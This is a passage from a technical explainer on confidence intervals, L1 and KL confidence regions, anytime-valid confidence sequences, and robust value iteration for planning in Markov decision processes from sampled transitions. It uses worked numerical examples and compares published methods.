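The number of transitions affects the width of the intervals only through a logarithm under a square root. The largest benchmark model that Meggendorfer and colleagues used has 299,024 transitions, nearly 50,000 times as many as the example, but its intervals are only 1.8 times as wide for the same number of trials. Matching the example's width takes 3.3 times as many trials of each pair.

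Increasing the number of transitions, K, widens the intervals proportionally more for rare successors. For a successor that never appeared in n trials, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is roughly ln(2K/δ)/n, so it grows with the logarithm rather than its square root. After 200 trials, the limit is 0.024 with six transitions and 0.075 with 299,024.

Almost all of the extra width comes from requiring all six intervals to be correct at once. Slack in the union bound adds very little. If the intervals failed independently, each with probability 0.1/6, the chance of at least one failure would be 9.6% instead of the 10% that the bound allows.

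The shares need not be equal, as long as the planner fixes them before looking at the outcomes. Giving B 0.09 of the budget and A only 0.01 would lower the upper limit on B's failure probability from 0.616 to 0.568, but it would widen Hoeffding's half-width for A from 0.109 to 0.126. This split is worthwhile if the decision depends mainly on B, though with only five trials, B's interval would remain wide under any split.

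### A ball around the whole distribution

Separate intervals don't account for how errors in one distribution offset each other. If the estimate for success is too high, the estimates for the other outcomes must be too low by the same total. An alternative is to bound the L1 distance, the sum over all successors of the absolute differences between the observed frequencies p̂ and the true distribution p. The simulation lemma also measures errors in L1 distance.

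Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved the usual bound in 2003. As Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) restate it in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, a distribution over k successors satisfies, after n trials,

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^k − 2) · e^(−nε²/2)

The factor 2^k − 2 comes from another union bound. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequency of any group of successors exceeds its true probability. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an excess of ε/2 or more by e^(−nε²/2). There are 2^k groups, but the observed frequency always equals the true probability for the empty group and the group of all successors, so the union bound only needs to cover the other 2^k − 2.

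If a pair has a share δ′ of the error budget, setting the right-hand side equal to δ′ gives the radius

ε = √(2 ln((2^k − 2)/δ′) / n)

The region for the pair is then the ball of all distributions within this distance of the observed frequencies. The region for the whole model contains every MDP whose distribution for each pair lies in that pair's ball.

With a failure probability of 0.05 allowed for each of the two pairs, the L1 ball has radius 0.219 for A and 1.384 for B. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart, so B's ball contains most of the possibilities. Both radii are exactly twice Hoeffding's half-widths of 0.109 and 0.692, because with three successors the ball's bound covers 2³ − 2 = 6 groups of successors and Hoeffding's covers six interval ends. The regions are also identical, because the three errors sum to zero. The largest error is therefore equal in size to the other two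 combined, which makes the L1 distance twice the largest error. With three successors, the ball has no advantage over Hoeffding's intervals, and Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower than Hoeffding's.

The two constructions differ more as the number of successors grows. Suppose an action has 50 successors, each seen four times in 200 trials, so that each observed frequency is 0.02. The pair again has a budget of 0.05.

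| Region | Highest probability allowed for one successor | Most probability that can shift between successors |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals | 0.158 | 0.86 |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals | 0.076 | 0.68 |
| L1 ball | 0.327 | 0.31 |

The ball allows the whole error to fall on a single successor, so the intervals give a much tighter bound when only one of the 50 successors is disastrous. But the intervals also allow the errors on many successors to go in the same direction, so the ball gives a tighter bound when half of the successors are bad. It limits their combined probability to 0.81, whereas the Clopper-Pearson intervals allow about 0.95.

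Neither result is good. For one group of successors chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most 0.096 with the same budget. The ball is larger because its bound must hold for all 2^50 groups at once, although a planner with fixed values for the next states needs only one average to be accurate. With k successors and n trials, the ball's radius scales roughly as √(k/n), so the number of trials must grow in proportion to k to keep the radius constant, whereas Hoeffding's half-width grows only as √(ln k).

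Mardia and colleagues derived a bound whose leading factor does not keep doubling with each extra successor. It helps when there are at least about as many successors as trials, which is also where a tighter bound is least useful. For five trials and 50 successors, Weissman's radius is 3.9 and theirs is about 1.9. The maximum distance is 2, so even the smaller radius rules out almost no distributions.

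### Exploration with L1 balls

The ball became popular through exploration algorithms. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) analyses MBIE, which puts a ball of Weissman's radius around each state-action pair's observed transition frequencies and an interval around each mean reward. MBIE then acts as if the most favourable model in the resulting region were true. A pessimistic planner can use the same region but assume the least favourable model.

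In their analysis, the number of trials needed for each state-action pair grows in proportion to the number of states. This growth comes from the logarithm of 2^k, where k equals the number of states if every state is a possible successor. Agarwal and colleagues' result for equal sampling does not include this factor of the number of states.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used L1 balls in UCRL2, an algorithm for problems without discounting. They measured its regret, the reward it loses over T steps compared with always acting optimally. For S states and A actions, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

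34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ))

The diameter D is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. "Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning" also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below 0.015 · √(D·S·A·T). Apart from constants and the logarithm, this is smaller than the paper's upper bound by a factor of √(D·S).

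Later work narrowed the gap by changing the confidence bounds. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) replaces the balls with bounds that use the observed variance. The resulting regret grows with √(D·Γ·S·A·T), where Γ is the largest number of possible next states for any state-action pair, so the improvement is clear when each action leads to only a few states. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) reports a variance-based algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, which means the ball's poor scaling comes from the bound rather than the planning problem.

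### Regions based on Kullback-Leibler divergence

Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, criticized the shape of the ball as well as its size. The ball can contain distributions that the data have ruled out. For example, B led to partial success once, but its ball includes distributions in which partial success is impossible. The ball also allows as much extra probability for a transition that never occurred as for one that occurred often. An optimistic planner therefore keeps giving an action some probability of reaching the best state, even after many trials in which it never did. A pessimistic planner does the same with the worst state.

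They proposed measuring distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p̂, p) = Σ p̂(s') · ln(p̂(s')/p(s'))

and taking as the region all distributions p with KL(p̂, p) ≤ C/n for a suitable constant C. The divergence is infinite if p gives probability zero to a successor that appeared, so the region never contradicts an observation. For a successor that did not appear, the largest probability allowed is 1 − e^(−C/n). This shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the Clopper-Pearson limit does, while the ball's allowance shrinks only with 1/√n.

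In the example, with three successors and a budget of 0.05 per pair, the bound of Mardia and colleagues gives C = 7.3 for 200 trials and C = 5.7 for five trials. The upper limit for a successor that never appeared in 200 trials is 0.036, compared with 0.109 from the ball and 0.024 from Clopper-Pearson. For B's failure probability, the KL upper limit is 0.68, barely below the ball's 0.692. The KL region is wider than the ball for probabilities near one half. A's success probability ranges from 0.465 to 0.726 in the KL region and from 0.491 to 0.709 in the ball.

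Filippi and colleagues' algorithm, KL-UCRL, has a regret guarantee of the same order as UCRL2's, and the constant C in their proof grows with the number of states. KL-UCRL performed better than UCRL2 in simulations on two small standard problems, RiverSwim and SixArms. Filippi and colleagues found the improvement largest where each state leads to few others. This is consistent with the geometry of the confidence regions, since such models have many transitions that never occur.

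### Saving budget through structure

A planner often knows which successor states are possible but not their probabilities. For instance, the rules of a network protocol determine which states can follow one another. Meggendorfer and colleagues showed how this knowledge reduces the number of intervals that need a share of the error budget.

A pair with one successor needs no interval, because the probability is 1. A pair with two successors needs one interval, because an interval for p gives an equally wide one for 1 − p, and both are correct or wrong together. The saving does not extend to three successors. If two estimates are each within c of the truth, the third probability is known only to within 2c. (Splitting a choice among many successors into a series of two-way choices gets around this.)

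If the trials of different pairs are independent, the probability that all M pairs' regions are correct is the product of their separate probabilities. Each region then needs a coverage probability of only (1 − δ)^(1/M), slightly less than the 1 − δ/M required by the union bound. For A and B, this raises each pair's allowed error probability from 0.05 to 0.0513 and narrows Hoeffding's intervals by about 0.3%. The union bound doesn't require independence, so it is safer when the outcomes of one pair influence how often the planner tries another.

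The larger savings depend on the planner's goal. Meggendorfer and colleagues focused on reachability, where the value of a policy is the probability that it ever reaches a set of goal states. The transition graph alone identifies states from which reaching the goal is certain or impossible, so their transitions need no budget. Transitions inside an end component also need no budget. An end component is a set of states within which a planner can stay forever and get from any state to any other. All of these states have the same best chance of reaching the goal, whatever the probabilities inside, so only the actions that can leave the component matter.

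Chains also reduce the number of probabilities to estimate. If a state has only one possible predecessor, the planner can estimate the probability of the two steps together instead of estimating each one. The idea extends to larger parts of a model, where the planner estimates only how often each way of behaving inside leads to each exit. Unlike a chain, a large part with loops can take so many steps to cross that a single sample of the exit requires more steps than estimating all the inner transitions.

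The researchers measured each saving on 26 versions of their nine benchmark models. The table shows how many times more trials their baseline of equally budgeted Hoeffding intervals needed.

| Change to the baseline | Smallest factor | Average | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval for two successors | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Independence across pairs | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Merging end components | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.61 |
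| Merging chains | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All of these, with corrected Wilson intervals | 1.22 | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| Also removing what is irrelevant to one particular goal | 1.60 | 90.6 | 1,579 |

The paper's summary gives an average of 1.00 for end components, but its figures for the separate models average 1.04. Only the Mars rover model had end components worth merging, where the factor was 1.43 or 1.61 depending on the model's size. The average of 90.6 in the last row comes mostly from one version of a Pac-Man model. The median, about 5, is a better guide to what a planner can expect.

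Those factors compare worst-case requirements. In a second test, the researchers simulated a fixed number of runs of each model and checked how few of them the improved method needed to match the baseline's interval for the goal probability. It needed between 2 and 134 times fewer. For one version of a protocol that assigns network addresses, it needed 455 runs instead of 61,140 to produce an interval 0.042 wide. For a wireless network model, it needed 179,046 runs instead of about 2.5 million, but the interval was still 0.91 wide, so both methods gave almost no information about the probability.

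### When the possible successors are unknown

Without a list of possible successors, the planner also has to allow for states that have never followed a given state-action pair. If the set of all states is known, the planner can treat every state as a possible successor, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. A state that has not followed the pair then gets an interval from 0 to some upper limit.

That upper limit stays above zero after any finite number of trials, because a successor with a small enough probability will almost certainly not have appeared. For example, a successor with a probability of 0.0005 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 200 trials.

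With discounting, overlooking such a successor has a limited effect. By Lobel and Parr's bound, overlooking a probability of 0.0005 in every state changes a value by at most 0.045 when γ is 0.9. The probability of eventually reaching a goal can change much more. For example, if an action reaches the goal with probability q and otherwise returns to the same state, repeating it forever reaches the goal with probability 1 when q is positive, however small, but with probability 0 when q is zero.

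Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, deal with this by assuming a number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability. If an action can leave a given set of states at all, the chance that n trials fail to show it is at most (1 − p_min)^n. To push this below an error tolerance α, the planner needs

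n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p_min)

With α = 0.0167 from the example and p_min = 0.05, ruling out one particular unseen successor takes 80 trials. Ruling out all unseen successors takes 139 trials by the union bound, because there can be up to 1/p_min = 20 successors and any of them might be missing.

B's five trials are too few to rule out failure on this basis. That would require p_min to be at least 0.559, but B has already led to two successors, so p_min can be at most 0.5.

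The intervals themselves provide another test. Suppose that the lower limits for the successors seen so far sum to more than 1 − p_min. If those limits are correct, less than p_min is left for everything else, which is too little for even one more successor, so the list is complete. (The preprint by Meggendorfer and colleagues gives the condition as a sum greater than p_min, which is not enough. With p_min = 0.1 and lower limits that sum to 0.5, half the probability could still belong to unknown successors.)

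This test requires no extra error probability, but it is weak. A's Clopper-Pearson lower limits are 0.513, 0.137 and 0.137, which sum to 0.787, so its 200 trials certify the list only if p_min exceeds 0.213. The counting argument requires a further 0.0167 of error probability, but it certifies the list for any p_min above about 0.037.

The assumption also limits how many ways the planner must split the budget, because each pair can have at most 1/p_min successors. With p_min = 0.05, A and B can together have at most 40 transitions. Splitting the budget 40 ways instead of six makes Hoeffding's intervals 18% wider.

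Until the list of successors is complete, Ashok and colleagues use only lower limits for the successors they have seen. They give the remaining probability a value of 0 when computing a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal, and 1 when computing an upper bound. In their example, an action reached the goal once in five trials and a dead end four times. With an error tolerance of 0.1 per transition, the lower limits are 0 for the goal and 0.32 for the dead end, so the upper bound on the chance of success is 0.68. Once the planner has seen all the successors, it can replace the 0 and 1 with the lowest and highest values among those successors.

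They tested the method on 16 models for 30 minutes each, once with the number of successors of each state-action pair known and once with only p_min known. If the planner knows the number, it can keep sampling a pair until it has seen all its successors. With the number known, the interval for the goal probability was less than 0.01 wide in 15 of the models. With only p_min, it was less than 0.1 wide in six models and ran from 0 to 1 in five. For a wireless network model, the width was 0 with the number known and 0.87 with only p_min.

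A trustworthy p_min is available in some applications. Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reactions, where bounds on the rates are typically known, and models written in the PRISM language, where the smallest probability can be read from the program text. Hospital records or a mailing firm's customer data do not include p_min, and it cannot be determined from the transition counts.

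## Do the bounds still hold if they are recomputed as data arrive?

The intervals and regions so far are valid when the planner fixes the number of trials in advance. A planner who can collect more data usually works in rounds. In each round, the planner samples for a while, then computes the intervals and the bounds on the value. The planner stops if the bounds are close enough together, and otherwise samples more and recomputes both.

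Each time a planner recomputes an interval, there is another chance that it will be wrong. Suppose an interval fails 5% of the time at any preset sample size. If a planner computes it after 100 trials and again after 200, at least one of the two fails about 8% of the time. With ten checks, at 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 trials, the chance of at least one failure is about 19%. The planner reports only the last interval, but which interval is last depends on the outcomes, so the 5% rate need not apply to it.

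### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

Kueffner and colleagues show the problem in an MDP with four states. The only action in the first state leads to the second state with an unknown probability p, and otherwise to a dead end. The only action in the second state always leads to the goal, so the probability of reaching the goal from the first state is p.

The planner computes an interval for each action, multiplies the two to get an interval for the value, and stops when the result is narrower than ε. If the planner has hardly tried the second action, that action's interval still runs from 0 to 1, so the interval for the value runs from 0 to U, the upper limit for p, and has width U. If ε equals p, the planner stops as soon as U falls below p, which is exactly when the interval no longer contains the true value. Every interval reported this way therefore misses the true value,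 even though the bounds are valid at each fixed sample size.

This works only if U falls below p at some point. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about random fluctuations, guarantees that it will. In n tosses of a fair coin, the typical error of the observed frequency shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the standard error. But the ratio of the actual error to the standard error keeps fluctuating, and its highest peaks grow like √(2 ln ln n), which is 1.97 at a thousand tosses, 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion. A fixed-sample interval extends a constant number of standard errors to each side, so the peaks eventually exceed that number. Kueffner and colleagues use this to prove that, for small enough error probabilities and a transition probability of one half, the chance that such an interval is correct at every sample size is zero. The result covers the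 Hoeffding, Clopper-Pearson and empirical Bernstein intervals.

The peaks can take many trials to overtake the half-width. For Hoeffding's interval at 90% confidence, it takes about e^20 trials, or 485 million. At the 98.3% level that A and B require, it takes e^120.

The choice of ε in the example is contrived, and some stopping rules leave the bounds valid. With a single transition and Hoeffding's formula, the width depends only on the number of trials (unless the interval is cut off at 0 or 1), so stopping at a chosen width is the same as fixing the number of trials in advance. The Clopper-Pearson width also depends on the observed frequency, and Jesse Frey showed in 2010 that stopping at a chosen width can reduce the interval's coverage probability below the stated level.

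A planner who wants a guarantee for every possible stopping rule needs all the intervals to be correct at once. If the chance that at least one interval is wrong exceeded δ, the rule "stop at the first wrong interval" would have an error probability above δ. A planner can't tell which intervals are wrong, so it couldn't follow this rule deliberately, but the four-state planner does so unintentionally.

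Most learning algorithms that work in rounds have given the whole error budget to each round. Kueffner and colleagues list six such works, published between 2021 and 2024, whose correctness proofs fail for this reason. Two of the six share an author with the 2026 paper. The proofs assume that an interval is as reliable when the algorithm stops as it is at a preset sample size. The algorithms may still give correct answers. Hoeffding's bound is so conservative that Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which an implementation using it fails reliably.

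### Spreading the error budget over the checks

The simplest fix is to choose the checking times in advance and divide the total allowed error probability among them. By the union bound, all the intervals then hold simultaneously with at least the intended probability, so the planner can keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit found so far.

Ashok and colleagues had already done this in 2019 by halving the share at every round, so that round i gets δ/2^i. Another choice is to let the share fall as 1/i², with a factor of 6/π² so that the shares add up to δ. With either choice, Hoeffding's half-width after n trials is, up to constants,

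√((g(n) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where g(n) is the price of repeated checking. Kueffner and colleagues work out how fast it grows.

| Spacing of the checks | g(n) with halved shares | g(n) with shares falling as 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| Even | n | ln n |
| In proportion to i² | √n | ln n |
| Doubling each time | ln n | ln ln n |

With evenly spaced checks and halved shares, as in the first entry, the logarithmic term in the half-width grows in proportion to the number of trials, so the intervals never shrink to a point. If a planner checks B's failure probability after every five trials, the half-width stays above √(ln 2/10), or 0.263, however many trials follow. Ashok and colleagues spaced their checks evenly, running 10,000 simulated paths in every round of their experiments. A pair that the process visits once in 100 paths gains about 100 trials a round, so with halved shares its half-width cannot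 fall below about 0.059.

Over a short run, halving can give slightly narrower intervals. With checks at 25, 50, 100 and 200 trials and the example's error probability of 0.0167, the half-width at the fourth check is 0.137 with halving and 0.142 with the 1/i² rule. By the twentieth check, after 13 million trials, the interval from halving is 29% wider than the one from the 1/i² rule.

Doubling the spacing between checks gives the slowest growth, but it leaves long gaps in which new data do not improve the bounds. Checking after every trial removes the gaps but widens the bounds. With the 1/i² rule, the half-width at 200 trials is 0.199, compared with 0.109 for a single preset check. Much of this widening is unnecessary, because the union bound treats the checks at 199 and 200 trials as separate experiments even though they share 199 outcomes.

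### Betting against a hypothesis

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. The best possible width has ln ln n in place of g(n). Doubling checks with 1/i² shares also give ln ln n, but a confidence sequence can achieve it with an interval after every trial.

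Many constructions use a gambling argument. To test whether a transition probability equals q, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if q were correct. If q is correct, no betting strategy gains on average. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching a wealth of 1/α, and let x be the chance of getting there. The expected final wealth is then at least x/α but cannot exceed 1, so x is at most α. This result, Ville's inequality, bounds the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α without a union bound over time.

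The planner runs this game on the same data for every candidate q and rejects q once the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α. The remaining candidates form the interval. With probability at least 1 − α, the interval contains the true probability at all times.

One way to bet is to predict the probability of each outcome from the earlier outcomes. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the predicted probability of what happened divided by its probability under q. Kueffner and colleagues use several prediction rules, including one that assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to an outcome that has occurred k times in n trials. This probability is never zero, so a single surprise cannot reduce the gambler's wealth to zero.

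B had no failures in five trials, and we can test whether its failure probability could be 0.5 or 0.7. With α = 0.0167, the gambler needs a wealth of 60 to reject either value.

| Trial | Predicted chance of no failure | Wealth against q = 0.5 | Wealth against q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2.00 | 9.26 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 3.20 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5.33 | 68.6 |

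In the first row, the prediction and the hypothesis of 0.5 both give the outcome a probability of 1/2, so the wealth against that hypothesis stays at 1. The hypothesis of 0.7 gives the same outcome a probability of 0.3, so the wealth against it rises to 0.5/0.3. After the fifth trial, the planner can reject 0.7 but not 0.5.

The five predictions multiply to 1/6, so the wealth against q is (1/6)/(1 − q)^5. This exceeds 60 when q is above 0.692, which is the upper limit. In general, the logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of q with its minimum at the observed frequency. The surviving candidates therefore form an interval, and a computer can find each end by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range containing that end.

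The Clopper-Pearson limit for five preset trials is 0.616, so allowing for repeated looks at the data loosens the limit by 0.076 here. For a successor that never appeared in 200 trials, the test gives an upper limit of 0.046, compared with 0.024 for Clopper-Pearson. Recomputing the Clopper-Pearson interval after every trial, with shares of the error probability proportional to 1/i², would give 0.076. For A's success probability, the test gives 0.472 to 0.719, about 1.45 times as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.513 to 0.683. A planner with a fixed data set, whose size did not depend on the outcomes, has no reason to use these wider bounds.

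Another construction, called stitching, divides time into stretches whose lengths grow exponentially. It applies Ville's inequality within each stretch and a union bound across them. The resulting confidence sequences have simple formulas and come in Hoeffding and Bernstein versions.

### Testing the expected next value directly

Since planning needs only the expected value of the next state, Kueffner and colleagues built a test that bounds this directly.

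The gambler now bets against a whole distribution Q over the successors. Each trial multiplies the gambler's wealth by the probability the gambler predicted for the successor that occurred, divided by its probability under Q. The region contains every distribution Q for which the wealth is at most 1/δ′, where δ′ is the pair's share of the error budget. The planner does not have to split that share among the successors.

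The region has as many dimensions as there are successors, but the planner needs only its least favourable point, the distribution in it with the lowest expected value. If every successor has appeared, that distribution has the form

Q(s') ∝ N(s,a,s') / (η + V(s'))

This shifts probability from successors with high values to successors with low values. The number η controls how much probability shifts, and bisection finds the η at which the wealth equals 1/δ′. If some successors have never appeared, the formula applies to those that have, and the remaining probability goes to the unseen successor with the lowest value.

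Suppose A and B each get a share of 0.05, and we predict successors by adding 1 to each count. For A, the worst distribution has success, partial success and failure probabilities of 0.477, 0.211 and 0.312, with an expected value of 0.582. For B, the probabilities are 0.249, 0.124 and 0.627, with an expected value of 0.311. Separate likelihood-ratio intervals with the same total budget give lower bounds of 0.578 for A and 0.234 for B. The direct test raises the bound by only 0.004 for A and by 0.077 for B, but A still has the higher bound.

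### How many samples the methods need

Kueffner and colleagues first compared the methods on single distributions with 2, 5, 10 or 50 successors and four shapes, ranging from nearly uniform to dominated by one successor. For each of the 16 combinations, they generated 20 random distributions and 40 random assignments of values to successors, and drew 100,000 samples from each distribution. They measured the average gap between the highest and lowest expected values that each method allowed at 90% confidence.

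The direct value test was always among the best. It was sometimes tighter than a Clopper-Pearson interval that uses the whole error budget at one preset time, because that interval bounds each probability separately. The methods with doubling checks did well at the checks but did not improve between them.

The second comparison covered 20 methods on 15 benchmark models with 62 to 345,120 states. Each method sampled until its interval for the probability of reaching a goal was narrow enough. The researchers averaged each method's sample count over ten runs per model, then divided it by the best method's count on the same model. A method's score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so a method with a score of 10 needed, on average, ten times as many samples as the best method on each model.

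| Method | When it updates the bounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value test | After every sample | 1.3 |
| Likelihood-ratio test for each transition | After every sample | 1.5 |
| Clopper-Pearson, halved shares | At doubling counts for each pair | 1.6 |
| Clopper-Pearson, 1/i² shares | After each round of sampling | 5.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson, halved shares | After each round of sampling | 19 |
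| Hoeffding, halved shares | After each round of sampling | 22 |
| Ashok and colleagues' method | After each round of sampling | 50 |

The first three methods divide the budget among the state-action pairs and then over time. Each pair has its own sequence, which advances when the process visits that pair, so the planner can revise the value bounds while sampling and steer towards the actions that currently look best. Dividing the budget by pair first seems to matter more than the choice of interval. Applying the halved Clopper-Pearson intervals to separate pairs instead of rounds reduces the score from 19 to 1.6, while replacing Hoeffding's intervals with Clopper-Pearson in the round-based version reduces it only from 22 to 19. Kueffner and colleagues conjecture that up-to-date bounds direct the sampling to the parts of the model that matter.

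The researchers summarise the result as 50 times fewer samples than the earlier sound method, comparing that method with the best one on each model. Against the direct value test alone, the ratio of the scores is about 38. Not all of the difference is statistical. The researchers reimplemented the 2019 method after finding that its original code did not divide the error budget properly, but they kept its widely spaced checks and its own sampling strategy. The Hoeffding entry with a score of 22 uses nearly the same statistics as the 2019 method.

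Some of the targets were also very loose. The required width was 0.05 for about half of the models but 0.7 and 0.9 for two wireless network models. Runs had a limit of 120 seconds, and a method that ran out of time was counted as using twice as many samples as the worst method. The direct value test ran out of time on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1.

The researchers left computing time out of the scores, reasoning that real samples usually require more resources than calculations. The direct value test had some numerical problems, which they handled by rounding conservatively. All the models had known successors, the planner could always return to the initial state, and the only objective was reaching a goal. The comparison therefore does not measure how the methods would perform with discounted rewards or an incomplete list of successors.

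### Samples from the same trajectory

In these experiments the planner sampled trajectories, each a record of one run through the model from state to state. The number of times it tried each state-action pair was random because it depended on where earlier transitions led.

Letting the outcomes determine the number of trials can distort the observed frequencies. Suppose an action returns to the same state with probability 0.7 and ends the run with probability 0.3. Each run contains exactly one ending, so the observed frequency of ending in a run of N trials is 1/N. Averaged over many runs, this frequency is 0.52 rather than 0.3, because short runs overstate the probability of ending by more than long runs understate it.

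Bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once remain valid when recomputed as data arrive, because the Markov property makes each trial of a state-action pair a fresh draw, however the process got there. Each pair can be pictured as having its own deck of cards, with the successor for each trial already written on the cards in order. Each visit to the pair turns over the next card. The cards in a deck are independent, and N(s,a) counts the cards turned over so far. A confidence sequence is correct at every depth of the deck at once, so it is correct at whatever depth the process reaches. The planner may choose actions based on earlier outcomes, as long as the choice cannot depend on cards still face down.

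An interval for a preset number of trials lacks this protection. If a pair can have at most 200 trials, the planner can divide its allowed error probability evenly among the 200 possible counts. For the example's transitions, this widens Hoeffding's half-width at 200 trials from 0.109 to 0.159. Neither repair helps if the recorded state omits something that affects the next transition, because the draws then depend on the past.

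### Splitting and trimming the data

Some proofs require independence as well as valid intervals. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) study planning from a fixed set of K trajectories, each H steps long, with transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. The planner works backwards from the last step. To get a tight bound, they treat the estimated values at step h + 1 as fixed when analyzing the transitions at step h, as if the two came from independent data.

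The bounds do not hold for trajectory data. The number of visits to a state at step h + 1 equals the number of transitions into it at step h, so the later counts contain information about the earlier outcomes. The planner's cautious value estimates depend on those later counts. Earlier work avoided the problem by using a separate batch of trajectories for each of the H steps, which leaves only 1/H of the data for each.

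Li and colleagues split the data only in two.

1. Half of the trajectories form the main set and the other half an auxiliary set.
2. For each state and step, the planner counts the visits in the auxiliary set, N_aux, and computes N_trim = N_aux − 10√(N_aux · ln(HS/δ)), or 0 if this is negative. S is the number of states.
3. The planner draws N_trim transitions from that state and step at random from the main set, or takes all of them if there are fewer.
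4. Planning uses only the transitions drawn in this way.

Li and colleagues use the auxiliary trajectories to set the sample sizes, so the sizes contain no information about the outcomes in the main set. The subtraction makes it very likely that the main set holds enough transitions. They then compare the trimmed data with an imaginary data set of exactly N_trim independent draws for each state and step. If the main set has too few transitions, they add fresh imaginary draws to make up the difference. The completed data have the same distribution as the independent data, and with probability at least 1 − 8δ no draws need to be added. A guarantee for independent samples therefore also holds for trajectories, with an extra error probability of 8δ.

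The constants work in a proof but are poorly suited to a small data set. N_trim is zero unless N_aux exceeds 100 · ln(HS/δ). With 20 states, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, the planner discards all data for any state and step with 760 or fewer auxiliary visits. With 10,000 visits in each half, it keeps about 7,200 of the 20,000 transitions. Even with one state and one step, the threshold is 230, which is more than the 205 trials of A and B combined.

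The device also requires the trajectories to be independent and to come from the same behaviour policy. Hospital records would violate this if doctors changed their treatments after seeing how earlier patients fared. A confidence sequence remains valid under such changes, because the doctors still choose each treatment before the next outcome is known. For discounted problems without a fixed end, Li and colleagues do not use the device and instead assume that every recorded transition is an independent draw. This assumption does not hold for data from one long trajectory.

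## How does a planner find the best policy for the worst plausible model?

A confidence region contains many models, and a policy has a different value in each of them. The policy's pessimistic value is the lowest of these values:

V_low(π, s) = min over models P in the region of V(π, s, P)

Here V(π, s, P) is the value of policy π from state s when the transition probabilities are P. The pessimistic value is the minimum over all models in the region, so it is at most the true value whenever the region contains the true model. As before, this holds for all policies and states at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

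The same argument limits how much a cautious planner can lose. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest pessimistic value and π* the policy that is truly best. If the region contains the true model, then

true value of π̂ ≥ pessimistic value of π̂ ≥ pessimistic value of π*

The loss from using π̂ is therefore at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of π*. Wide uncertainty about other policies does not increase this bound, which is the advantage Buckman and colleagues claimed for pessimism.

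Finding π̂ by checking every policy is impractical. With only 20 states and five actions, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, ways to assign one action to each state. Dynamic programming avoids checking them all, as it does when the transition probabilities are known.

### The robust Bellman equation

The robust version of the Bellman equation replaces the expected next value with the lowest expected next value that the region allows:

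V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over p of Σ p(s') · V(s') }

The inner minimum is over the distributions p that the region permits for the pair (s,a). Researchers often describe it as the move of an opponent, called nature, who sees the planner's action and then picks the worst permitted distribution.

Petrik's tutorial *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 inventory research and to Satia and Lave's 1973 work on MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) studied interval MDPs in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, their term for these models. They gave each state an interval of values and adapted value iteration to find the best policy by either a pessimistic or an optimistic criterion. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision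 Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, extended the method from intervals to other sets of distributions, including confidence regions estimated from counts. Iyengar also identified rectangularity as the condition under which the equation gives the exact worst case. Rectangularity means that nature's choice for one state-action pair does not restrict its choices for the others.

Robust value iteration solves the equation.

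1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For each state-action pair, find the permitted distribution with the lowest expected next value. Multiply that expected value by γ and add the reward.
3. Replace each V(s) with the highest result among the actions available in s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than η(1 − γ)/γ in a round. Every value is then within η of the solution.
5. In each state, choose the action that gave the highest result in the last round.

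Iyengar proved that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration. Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most d in every state. Let p be the worst plausible distribution for V at some state-action pair. Under p, the expected next value of U is at most d higher than that of V, and the minimum for U is no higher than its value under p. The same holds with U and V exchanged, so the two minima differ by at most d, and discounting reduces this to γd. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, 66 rounds bring the error from at most 10 to below 0.01.

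If the planner starts from zero and no reward is negative, the values rise from round to round and never exceed the solution, so the planner can stop early and still have a valid lower bound. The policy from the last round has a pessimistic value at least as high as the values in that round.

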